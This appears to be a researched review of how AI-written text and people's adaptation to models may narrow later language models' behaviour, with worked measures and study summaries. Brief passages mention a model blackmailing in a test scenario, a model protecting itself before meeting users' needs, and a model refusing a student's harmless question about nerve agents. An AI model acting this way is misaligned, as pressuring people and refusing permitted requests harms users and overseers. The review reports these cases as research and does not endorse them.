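# Training-data feedback loops: how AI-written text and people's adjustments to AI can narrow the behaviour of later models

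## The proposed loop and the training process behind it

In a training-data feedback loop, the output of one machine-learning model becomes training data for a later one. Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are open to such loops because developers train them largely on text from the web, which now includes a lot of text that earlier language models wrote. It also includes tutorials, prompting guides and worked examples by people who have adapted the way they work to how those models behave.

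The best-known worry about such loops is model collapse, in which models that train repeatedly on model output lose rare content and eventually quality. A separate claim is that a released model's habits can spread to later models. The released model may show behavioural narrowing, meaning that it gives a smaller range of responses than its human training text, or the task, would support. If text with this habit goes online and developers collect it for training, their next models may learn the habit, even at companies that had nothing to do with the original model. Researchers have mostly studied the steps in this process separately, so judging the claim requires knowing at what stage of a model's development each step would occur.

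### From web pages to an assistant

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that together turn text into a prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word). Most commercial developers have stopped publishing what they train on. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, found no specific account of training data in the post-2023 model reports they reviewed, and suggest that copyright lawsuits may be the reason. The fullest descriptions therefore come from groups that release everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models from the Institute of Foundation Models.

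Training starts with a web corpus, a large collection of pages that software gathers automatically. Much of it usually comes from Common Crawl, a foundation that publishes a fresh snapshot of the web roughly every month; the one for November 2026 holds 2.2 billion pages. Ettinger and colleagues began with 104 of these snapshots, running to the end of 2024 and containing 252.6 billion documents. Filters for spam, length, repetition and language left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The team then scored the remaining documents for quality with a small classifier. Its examples of good text included UltraChat and WildChat, two collections of chatbot conversations, so a page that reads like an exchange with an assistant may well score high. The highest-scoring pages could enter the training mix up to seven times, while many of the lowest-scoring were left out.

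Pretraining, the first and longest stage, uses this corpus. The model predicts the next token at each position, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, 76 percent of them from Common Crawl, and the largest K2-Horizon model on 15.1 trillion. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Predicting a speech or a forum quarrel well requires some representation of the people talking, and *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a base model can therefore simulate many characters, including an AI assistant. Given the transcript of a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant, a base model will write the assistant's next reply before anyone has trained it to be an assistant.

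The next stage, midtraining, is shorter and uses selected data. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with more specialised material such as code, mathematics and text written as instructions. Frontier models now go through such a stage, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), though developers have published little about how they build it. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens. More than half were synthetic, mostly meaning that a language model wrote or rewrote the text, so developers add model-written text deliberately at this stage.

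Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. Preference tuning pushes it towards the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning has it produce its own answers and strengthens those that score highly. Developers choose the samples and scores to encourage particular behaviour, but the effects can spread further than they intended. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models, that training even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's understanding of what it is. Their example is a rule always to recommend professional help when emotional topics come up, which could generalise into a tendency to protect itself before meeting the needs of the person asking.

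After release, people use the assistant and publish some of what it writes, and crawlers continue to collect web pages. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that its crawler captured 2.14 billion pages between August 7 and 20, 2026, including 0.7 billion at addresses it had never visited before. Developers draw on crawls like this one to build the next generation, meaning the next round of training and release. From what the makers of Llama, GPT and Phi disclosed, Vu and colleagues conclude that developers reuse earlier models' training data and add newly collected web text, so new pages join a large stock of older ones. New pages can also take a long time to reach a released model. Olmo 3 appeared in late 2025, but its web pages dated from no later than December 2024 and its copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, so a prompting guide from January 2025 could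 only have been included in a later model.

### A hypothetical case: estimates and scenarios

In a hypothetical case, a project manager asks an AI assistant how long it will take to move a company's records to a new database. The assistant lists what could affect the timing but gives no figure. The manager presses for a single number and gets much the same list. The manager then asks for three scenarios with the assumptions behind each, and the assistant gives an excellent answer: six weeks if the old records are clean, ten weeks if they need the usual repairs, and five months if two departments disagree about the format.

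So the manager stops asking for estimates. This is a practitioner adjustment, meaning a change in how someone phrases requests, designs work or sets expectations because of how a model behaves. Some months later, the manager publishes a guide to planning with AI that advises readers to ask for scenarios and includes a dozen sample prompts, each followed by the assistant's answer. A crawler copies the page, it passes the filters, and a developer trains the next model on it.

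Pretraining on the guide pushes the new model towards expecting assistants to answer planning questions with scenarios, and users to ask for scenarios. The guide has no example of a person asking for one number and getting it. The old model may have been able to give one, and the new model probably can too.

The manager's advice might have an effect even without the sample answers. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When the researchers told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training had included no demonstrations of this. But that training repeated one statement many times. A single guide would be a tiny part of trillions of tokens, so the example only matters if many people publish similar guides.

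Post-training could still correct the habit, for example by including requests for a single estimate with direct answers. But the developer has to know that there is something to correct, and users who have stopped asking for estimates no longer complain about not getting them. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, suspect that when safety training barely covers a kind of situation, a model tends to fall back on what pretraining led it to expect. If the same is true of ordinary habits, the model may keep this one, because post-training probably includes few examples of a request that users rarely send.

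The expectation about users is harder for post-training to change because post-training, as Marks and colleagues describe it, works on the assistant's side of the dialogue. Post-training could even reintroduce the expectation. Some reinforcement learning for the largest *K2-Horizon* model may pair it with a simulated user. If a model that expects users to request scenarios played that user, requests for estimates would rarely come up.

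### Two channels in one guide

The model wrote the sample answers in the guide. AI-written text can also enter training data without a guide, because people post assistants' output and some developers add it on purpose. About 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining data for *K2-Horizon* are synthetic, many of them from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model by OpenAI. When the K2 team had that model write programming tasks, 73 percent of them ended with "Good luck!", often with a rocket emoji. The team removed the phrase. A preference for scenarios over estimates would be harder to remove, because it has no fixed wording for a filter to match.

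The prompts and the advice are adjusted human text, because a person wrote them and they reflect an adjustment to a model. A detector of AI-written text would not be expected to flag them. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023) gave an early warning about this channel in *Human Learning by Model Feedback*, a study of image generation. They collected 107,051 threads, each a series of prompts in which someone tried to get one picture from the image generator Midjourney. In the 645 threads with at least ten prompts, the prompts grew longer and the share of stock phrases such as "8K" and "highly detailed" rose. Some of this was people adding details they had left out, but some of it looked like adaptation to wording that suited the model. The researchers warned that training on such prompts would give a model "even more 'model-like' behaviour", though they did not test this by training one.

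The formal account of the loop by Vu and colleagues covers only the model-written channel. In it, several developers each train a first model on a shared public dataset $P$ and a private dataset $R_k$, where $k$ is the developer's number. In every later round $t$ the current models jointly generate new public text $G_t$, the developers collect it, and each of them updates its model. In simplified notation:

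$$M_k^{\text{new}} = \text{Train}(M_k^{\text{old}};\ P,\ R_k,\ G_t)$$

$M_k$ is the developer's model, before and after the update, and Train is the developer's training procedure. A weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets the share of generated text in the blend, so the update uses no generated text at 0 and only generated text at 1. The two original datasets contain only real data, and $G_t$ contains only generated data. The manager's prompts fit in neither category, because a person wrote them but would have written something else if the assistant had given estimates.

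### The five premises

As a claim about language models in general, the story of the guide rests on five premises:

1. Released models behave more narrowly than the text they trained on.
2. People adjust to that behaviour and publish text that reflects the adjustment.
3. Such text, along with text the models wrote, survives filtering and enters the corpora of later models.
4. Training on it changes how those later models behave, despite post-training.
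5. The change persists or grows over further generations.

A break in any of these weakens the loop. If released models were as varied as their data, there would be no habit to pass on. If post-training reliably overrode what pretraining had taught about estimates, the guide would have no effect even if it were in every training corpus. Some breaks would weaken the loop less than others. If practitioners adjusted in private and published nothing about it, only the adjusted human text would be missing from the web, because assistants' answers would still reach it through other people's posts.

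Evidence for one of the premises may also leave open how strongly it holds. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well, and its rate of blackmail in a test scenario fell from 65 to 19 percent. In their experiments, improvements of this sort lasted through reinforcement learning. So text in the style of pretraining data can change an assistant's behaviour, and the change can persist through post-training. But they had a model write the text for this purpose and trained on large amounts of it after ordinary pretraining. It is much less clear that guides scattered through a web corpus have a similar effect.

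How far a habit grows, and whether it fades once its cause is removed, depends on how much of it each generation inherits from the last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that post-training by itself makes each generation avoid single estimates in 10 percent of planning answers, and that each generation also inherits half of its predecessor's rate through the data. The rate then goes from 10 to 15 to 17.5 percent and levels off at 20. If the developer later removes the cause from post-training, the rate halves with each generation, to 10 percent, then 5, and so on. If each generation instead inherited all of its predecessor's rate, the rate would climb by 10 points a generation while the cause lasted and stay at the level it had reached after the cause was removed.

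## What behavioural narrowing is and how it is measured

Behavioural narrowing is always judged by comparison, either with the human text a model trained on or with the responses that would suit the task. A model that gives the same answer every time may therefore be narrow, or the task may have only one suitable answer.

Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, express the comparison with human text as an inequality:

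$$\text{Dispersion}(h(x) \mid x \sim P_{\text{gen}}) < \text{Dispersion}(h(x) \mid x \sim P_{\text{src}})$$

Here $P_{\text{gen}}$ is the distribution of the model's responses to a task, and $P_{\text{src}}$ is the distribution of human responses in its training data. The function $h$ picks out one attribute of a response, such as how positive a book review is, and Dispersion is any measure of spread. Wu and colleagues took human reviews of 742 books from the website Goodreads and had several models review the same books. On a sentiment scale from 0 to 1, the average for a book's human reviews could fall almost anywhere, while the average for reviews by Llama-2-chat, a model from Meta, was mostly above 0.85. They could only assume that the models had trained on Goodreads reviews.

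Narrowing is different from model collapse, because a model can be narrow even if people wrote all of its pretraining data. It is also different from similarity between models, because a model can repeat itself without resembling the others. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) put 96 requests such as "Name a tree" to 105 models, usually eight times each, and asked for one word in reply. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese all eight times, while other models tend to say cheddar. Such repetition is a sign of narrowing but doesn't prove it, because some questions have only one good answer.

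Narrowing can also be useful. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4's solutions to programming problems used a smaller range of algorithms than human solutions did, but that a larger share of them were correct and efficient. The smaller range satisfies the inequality, but most developers would welcome the overall result.

### Three hard cases

The two baselines, human text and the task, can give different results. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of asking how many divisors 196 has. People sometimes get such questions wrong, so a model that always gives the correct answer, nine, has a smaller range than human text, but no other answer would suit the task. The method can vary, however, since one can either factorise 196 into $2^2 \times 7^2$ and multiply $3 \times 3$, or list the divisors in pairs. Judged against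 the task, a model that only ever factorised would be narrow in its methods but not in its answers.

The decision to refuse a dangerous request should also be uniform. A developer wants the model to refuse every request for instructions for making a nerve agent, however it is phrased. A hundred refusals in a hundred samples would not be narrowing relative to the task. But if the model also refused to tell a student how nerve agents affect the body, it would be ruling out answers that the task supports. The explanation given with a refusal can also reasonably vary, since a worried parent and a novelist need different help.

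Poems should usually vary in more than their wording. Fifty poems that all compare time to a river are narrow in their imagery even if no two share a line. Poets used this image long before language models existed, so only a comparison with human poems would show how much of the repetition comes from the model.

The project manager's assistant in the earlier example is narrow relative to the task because it never gives a single estimate, which would sometimes be a good answer. Whether it is also narrow relative to human text depends on how often human planners avoid giving a number, and they may well do so often.

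### Entropy and similarity

The simplest measure works when answers are short enough to count. Suppose a model names a tree eight times and says oak four times, maple twice, and pine and birch once each. The entropy of its answers, in bits, is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 2 + 0.125 \times 3 + 0.125 \times 3 = 1.75$$

The entropy would be 0 bits if all eight answers were "oak" and 3 bits if all eight were different trees. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common answers that would be just as varied, which here is about 3.4.

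Longer responses rarely match word for word, so researchers usually convert each one to an embedding, a list of numbers computed by a separate model so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, and "time is a river" were (1, 0), "time is a stream" (0.96, 0.28) and "time is a thief" (0.6, 0.8). The river and the stream would have a similarity of 0.96, the stream and the thief 0.8, and the river and the thief 0.6. The mean similarity would be 0.79, even though "time is a thief" expresses a quite different idea from the other two.

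Researchers can apply the same arithmetic to pooled responses from different models, but they have to distinguish the result from variety within each model. Suppose one model always says oak and another always says maple. Their pooled answers have an entropy of 1 bit, the same as if each model independently said oak half the time and maple half the time. But in the first case each model has an entropy of 0 and the two never agree, while in the second each has an entropy of 1 bit and they agree half the time.

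None of these numbers directly measures whether a reader would care about the difference. Jain and colleagues had 11 people judge whether pairs of answers were meaningfully different. The distance between embeddings had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the majority's judgement overall, but only 0.43 on questions with a single correct answer, where rewording an answer can change its embedding without making it meaningfully different.

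### The "Artificial Hivemind" results

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, used embeddings to measure how varied models' answers to real requests are. They extracted 26,070 open-ended queries from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and picked 100 for the main test. They tested more than 70 models and cover 25 in the main results. Each model answered each query 50 times, at settings that allowed a lot of randomness. In 79 percent of cases, the 50 answers had a mean similarity above 0.8.

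Answers from different models were nearly as close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. When the researchers asked for a motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

It is hard to say how high a similarity of 0.8 is. Random pairs of responses from the whole pool scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues offer this only as a guide to the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) calculated a stricter baseline from the original responses, using pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the team identified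 different ideas, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. The same-prompt pairs that Jiang and colleagues reported exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. So the responses converge somewhat more than answering the same question would explain, but much less than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

*Artificial Hivemind*'s best-known example is a plot of metaphors for time, which shows a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each response compared time to. In the original responses they obtained, 90 percent used a river, 3 percent used weaving, and the rest used various rarer images. One dominant answer suggests, if anything, narrower behaviour than two would. But neither team measured how often people choose the river. Schaeffer and colleagues did run a small pilot with crowdsourced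 human answers, but left it out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Comparisons with people

*The One-Word Census* uses one-word answers, which avoid the problem of interpreting embeddings. For 20 of the categories, Parikh had human data from psychologists who asked people to list members of a category and recorded what they listed first. The models' answers were more concentrated than the people's in 18 of the 20. On average, the most common answer made up 69 percent of the models' answers and 36 percent of the people's. For trees, oak made up 95 percent of the models' answers and 31 percent of the people's. The comparison is inexact because the people were American undergraduates in about 2004 and were making lists, but a more mixed group would probably have given more varied answers.

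Parikh also checked whether the models were just repeating common words. The top answer in a category took 63 percent on average, but it would have taken 12 percent if the models had picked from their own pool of answers in proportion to each word's frequency in ordinary text. This is close to the comparison the first premise needs, although a word's frequency in text is not the same as how often people would give it as an answer.

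Longer writing shows a similar gap. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), six models wrote maths problems and feedback on essays. Their maths problems were 41 to 112 percent more similar to one another than problems written by people were. Their feedback was 27 to 50 percent more similar, rising to between 48 and 59 percent when the researchers masked superficial differences. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with human stories from a Reddit writing forum. The models' stories were more alike according to both human judges and automatic methods.

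### How post-training narrows a model

One cause is the taste of the people who rate answers for preference tuning. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call it typicality bias: raters favour text that feels familiar, even when it is no better. They model the reward that a rater gives to answer $y$ to prompt $x$ as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

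The first term is the answer's real usefulness, and $\epsilon$ is noise. The probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that a base model gives the answer stands in for familiarity, and $\alpha$ is the weight raters put on familiarity. To estimate $\alpha$, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, in which both answers had the same correctness score. The estimates were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, so raters preferred the more predictable answer.

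Tuning usually rewards high-scoring answers while penalising the model for moving away from the base model. If $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty, the best policy for the tuned model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma} \exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Suppose a base model asked for a metaphor for time says river with probability 0.6 and thief with probability 0.4, and the two are equally good. With $\alpha = 0.57$ and an invented $\beta$ of 0.1, $\gamma$ is 6.7, and

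$$P(\text{river}) = \frac{0.6^{6.7}}{0.6^{6.7} + 0.4^{6.7}} \approx 0.94$$

The entropy falls from 0.97 bits to 0.34. With no typicality bias, $\gamma$ would be 1 and the probabilities would stay where they were.

Optimising for reward can concentrate probability even without typicality bias. If river were really better by 0.1 on the reward scale, unbiased tuning would raise it from 60 to 80 percent. If thief were better by 0.1, unbiased tuning would raise thief to 64 percent, but with typicality bias river would still be the more likely answer, at 85 percent. These figures show the direction of the effect but not its size in any real model, because developers choose their own penalties and the researchers estimated $\alpha$ from the average probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of a whole answer.

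A narrow model may still be able to produce the less typical answers it tends to leave out. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking the model for, say, five jokes with a probability for each, instead of one joke. In creative writing, this raised variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over a plain request and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety.

Typicality bias can't be the whole explanation, because much of the narrowing seems to happen before preference tuning begins. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested two open model families, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of post-training. For most of the 100 *Artificial Hivemind* queries, the mean similarity between responses was already above 0.7 after supervised fine-tuning, and later stages added little. The team then fine-tuned a base model on general examples plus 30 metaphors, none on the topics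 to be tested. The model still favoured a single image for four topics out of five. When the team added one example comparing time to a sandwich, the model did not learn the comparison, and 48 percent of its metaphors for time were rivers. It learned the comparison only after the team included five to seven copies of the example. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly brings out preferences from pretraining.

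Parikh found much the same with one-word answers from Olmo 3.1 32B. Their average entropy fell from 3.19 bits in the base model to 1.35 after supervised fine-tuning and 1.09 at the end of training, equivalent to going from about nine equally common answers to about two. Some of the first drop only reflects the model learning to answer the question. In 68 percent of categories, the base model already ranked the 105 models' most popular answer first among the leading candidates. An exception was "Pick a word", for which 46 percent of the 105 models' answers were "serendipity". The Olmo base model never produced that word in 199 valid attempts, but after fine-tuning it did so 14 percent of the time.

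Other work suggests that variety is lost later in training. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), a study by Liu found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference tuning reduced it. The findings may differ partly because the studies used different measures, but the stage at which variety is lost matters for the feedback loop. If pretraining forms a model's preferences, text from earlier models could shape them. But if the narrowing comes mostly from raters' tastes, each developer could produce the same narrow habits independently, even without training on other models' text.

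### A recognisable style

Post-training also changes how a model writes. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base models and their post-trained versions continue the openings of human-written scientific abstracts, fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news articles. They kept only continuations within 20 percent of the length of the human original, then measured how much of the human and model text appeared word for word in a large collection of public text from before 2023. In all five genres, the human writing had the most matching text and the post-trained models' writing had the least.

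The difference was much larger with detectors of AI-written text. One detector, Pangram, flagged 98.5 percent of the post-trained models' continuations and only 9.2 percent of the base models'. Another, GPTZero, flagged 84.5 and 2.9 percent. So these detectors respond mainly to the style of an assistant, and much less to the fact that a machine wrote the text.

In many models this style has a fairly simple internal basis. Anand and colleagues averaged the difference in internal activity between the base and post-trained versions to get a single direction, then removed it while the post-trained model was writing. Pangram's detection rate fell by 73 to 98 percentage points in 8 of 11 models, but by less than 6 in Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. However, a style could be detectable no matter how varied the texts were, so the study is better evidence that post-training moves models away from human text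 than that it reduces their range.

### Whether newer models are more varied

Newer models might be narrower if they inherited narrow habits from their predecessors, although changes in post-training could have the same effect. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. It measured distance as 1 minus cosine similarity, and only between models from different providers. The average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 when models had to think of unusual uses for everyday objects, but only from about 0.34 to 0.32 on the *Artificial Hivemind* queries. Each model answered each prompt once, so these results can't show whether any one model became more repetitive.

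*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) reports that newer models write news text with less varied grammar and vocabulary than older ones. However, the newer models it tests are instruction-tuned and the older ones are base models, so post-training may explain the difference better than age.

Other results show newer models becoming more varied, or at least less alike. Parikh scored each model by how surprising its answers were given the other models' answers. A score one bit higher means the other models were half as likely to give those answers. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score of the 105 models, at 1.00 bits. The later Opus 5 scored 1.67 and Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98, though Opus 5.5 scored only 1.35. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional over time, but Parikh found no clear trend across the six main families after separating small models from large ones.

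A high score doesn't always mean more variety, because a model can give the same unusual answer every time, as Fable 5 did with gouda. DeepSeek's high score did reflect more variety, since V3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories and the later V3.2 did so in only 7. DeepSeek built V3.2 by further training the same base model, so a developer can widen a model's range without starting again. The next DeepSeek models lost much of the gain in surprise.

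Vocabulary has also grown. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) finds larger vocabularies in models from 2026 than in models from 2024, mostly because the newer models write more. In *The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (2026), students learning English wrote essays with more varied vocabulary when more advanced models helped them. This result concerns variety within each essay, and essays with varied vocabulary could still resemble one another.

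Some models are more varied than the human text they are supposed to match. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that output can be too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset. In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), giving the model a different author biography for each text lowered the similarity among its literary chapters from 0.682 to 0.580, and the AI-written texts were on average more varied within a genre than human ones. With a plain request for the first chapter of a literary novel, newer models were not notably more varied than older ones. Most people probably make plain requests, so the text they publish is likely to reflect a model's default range, even when a careful prompt would produce a much wider one.

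## How people adjust to models and write the adjustment down

Many people make plain requests and accept what comes back, but others learn what a model handles well and change what they ask for. The second premise of the loop is that people make such adjustments and publish text that reflects them. Whether this text would narrow the training data for later models depends on the kind of adjustment.

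### Four kinds of adjustment

One way people adjust is by rephrasing a request until the model gives a good result. If many people settle on the same wording or format, the range of prompts narrows, though the range of answers may not.

People may also stop making requests that fail, as the manager did with single estimates. If enough users give up on the same request, this adjustment would narrow the data most directly, because a whole type of exchange would be missing. It is also the hardest adjustment to study, since chat logs don't show which requests people have stopped making. None of the studies discussed below measured it.

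A third kind of adjustment is picking up a model's vocabulary, often without noticing. If many people learn the same words from a few models, their writing becomes more alike, and the models' word choices enter text that no model wrote.

Other writers try not to sound like a model by avoiding words and punctuation that readers associate with AI. Moving away from the models' habits should make the training data more varied, but only if writers don't all replace those habits with the same ones.

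People can also change their behaviour because they think it will train future models. *Role Reversals*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an experiment in which participants who thought they were helping to train an AI were more likely to reject an unfair split of money, even at a cost to themselves. They kept doing so later, when no AI was involved.

### Learning what to ask for

Don-Yehiya and colleagues made an early attempt to measure rephrasing, using Midjourney prompts from early 2023. They tracked how prompts changed over a thread and compared successful prompts with unsuccessful ones. A prompt counted as successful if the user asked for an enlarged version of one of its images. Successful prompts averaged 16.7 words and the others 14.8, and stock phrases made up 10.9 percent of the words in successful prompts and 9.6 percent in the others. A classifier given only the prompt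 could identify the successful ones 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some wordings therefore worked slightly better, which gave users a reason to move towards them.

The evidence on why prompts changed over a thread is mixed. Sentences became more complex, which is consistent with users adding missing details, but successful prompts did not use more concrete words than the others, as they might have if detail mattered. Users also repeated words more, which is consistent with adapting to Midjourney, because repetition adds little content. The prompts also became more predictable to GPT-2, an early language model, but this is weaker evidence of adaptation because longer texts tend to be more predictable. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not estimate how much each explanation contributed.

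Prompt lengths also converged. Threads whose prompts grew had started with shorter prompts than threads whose prompts shrank, but both groups ended at similar lengths. The initial difference is partly a result of sorting threads by whether their prompts grew or shrank, since a short prompt has more room to grow.

The researchers warned especially about using such prompts for preference tuning, because a successful prompt and its image look like ready-made human feedback. The measured effects were small, though, and most threads stopped after one or two prompts.

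A randomised experiment gives better evidence that models cause such changes. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, gave 1,893 people at least ten attempts each to reproduce a target image. Some used OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 and others used its successor, DALL-E 3, without knowing which they had. The people with DALL-E 3 got closer to the target. Running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3 produced 51 percent of the improvement. The other 49 percent came from people writing different prompts for the better model. When GPT-4 rewrote people's prompts without their knowledge before DALL-E 3 received them, 58 percent of the improvement disappeared.

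Because people adapt to whichever model they have, an adjustment may not outlast the model that caused it. If a new assistant readily gave single estimates, some managers would find out and start asking for them again. But the participants in the experiment had to keep trying, and the best of them earned a bonus, whereas someone who gave up on a request a year ago may never learn that it now works. Published prompts also stay the same when models change. Jahani and colleagues note that many prompt libraries and tutorials present prompts as reusable, even though a prompt that works with one version of a model may fail with the next.

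### Models' words in human speech

Human writing has changed noticeably since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) compared student reports and found that uses of "enhance" rose from 14 to 122, and that about 40 percent of the words tracked became significantly more common. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that AI-associated words became more common in news writing while matched comparison words did not, although the change was smaller than in scientific English. According to *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026), the share of medical preprints with an em dash in the discussion section roughly tripled, to almost one in five in 2025.

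A model may have written or edited the text, so none of this shows that people have picked up the models' habits. Unscripted speech is a better test. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) analysed podcasts. The latest version of the study runs to April 2026 and covers 824,634 episodes that passed a check for conversation and spontaneity. To find the words that ChatGPT favours, the researchers had GPT models edit human-written texts, then compared word counts before and after.

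They then estimated how often people would have used each favoured word if ChatGPT had never existed. To do this, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of words that GPT models neither favour nor avoid. They chose the weights so that the mix's frequency matched the favoured word's as closely as possible before ChatGPT's release. The estimated effect is the gap between the two frequencies after the release.

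In science and technology podcasts, the gap for "delve" was 44 percent between 13 and 18 months after the release (95 percent confidence interval 22 to 63 percent). It was 32 percent in education podcasts and 31 percent in business podcasts, though the education result was not quite statistically significant. In sports podcasts, the word was slightly less common than its control. Of the 36 words that GPT models favoured most, 28 became more common relative to their controls and 8 became less common. The change was clear for 13 of the 28 and 2 of the 8. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a separate analysis of 22 million words of podcast speech, which also found speakers moving towards the models' vocabulary.

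It is difficult to prove that ChatGPT caused this rise, because it had one release date and no comparable population went without it. Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had been released on each of 28 earlier dates and found no similar rise, so the change did not just continue an old trend. But ChatGPT may have affected the words used as controls. Speakers may also have learned "delve" from one another or from AI-edited articles, in which case ChatGPT's influence would be indirect.

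The researchers therefore added an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms for an object, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After a three-minute distraction, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent of the time, and only 15 noticed a pattern in its vocabulary. So chatbots can directly change people's word choice, at least for a few minutes, but the experiment didn't test whether the change would last for months.

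Use of "delve" in the podcasts peaked around mid-2024, then fell to 15 percent below the control in science and technology podcasts and 35 percent below it in a sample from all categories. Other favoured words, including "boast" and "meticulous", stayed above their controls.

Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language is no longer an independent anchor protecting later models from collapse. This goes further than their measurements support. A 44 percent rise in the use of a rare word changes very little text, and the study did not measure whether people's speech became less varied overall.

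### Writing so as not to sound like a model

"Delve" may have become less common partly because writers deliberately avoid it. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) counted words in about 1.3 million abstracts of scientific preprints from 2018 to 2024. The use of "delve" and "intricate" fell soon after March and April 2024, when researchers publicly identified such words as typical of ChatGPT. The use of "significant", which ChatGPT also overuses but which attracted less attention, kept rising.

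Other researchers had suggested that the fall came from the release of a new model, GPT-4o, in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that the fall began too early for that. The podcast data can't show which explanation is right, because use of the word there began to fall when GPT-4o was released for free and publicity about "delve" was growing. OpenAI's later model GPT-5 also has a much weaker preference for the word. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) looked at computer science abstracts from 2013 to 2025 and found that words that reflect style rather than topic were far more likely to rise and then fall in use during the period of language models than before it.

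Avoiding the best-known signs of AI writing may do little to make training data more varied. Geng and Trotta suspect that many authors still use language models but remove these signs or tell the model to leave them out. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited AI-written drafts to match their own style. They removed 23 percent of the em dashes but seldom removed words associated with AI. Such text would still contain most of the model's patterns, but a filter that looked for the best-known ones would miss it.

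*Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026), a University of Amsterdam thesis, tested what happens when people keep trying to sound human. It began with 21 short news articles by GPT-5.2. Five people edited each article in turn, each trying to make the version they received read more convincingly as human writing. They also saw two examples of the style to avoid. After the first round, GPT-5.2 produced these examples by imitating the previous person's edits, so the model seemed to be catching up. However, it was only shown the edits in its prompt and was not retrained.

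Of the 105 participants, 100 believed they had made the text more human, but no readers checked this. The vocabulary became less varied. Mezeklieva measured roughly how many words a text can run before repetition lowers the share of distinct words to 72 percent, and this length fell by an average of 10.4 words per round. It also fell when she pooled all the articles from a round, so differences between editors' word choices did not offset the loss of variety within each text. Sentence structure did not change consistently, and a small rise in errors was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

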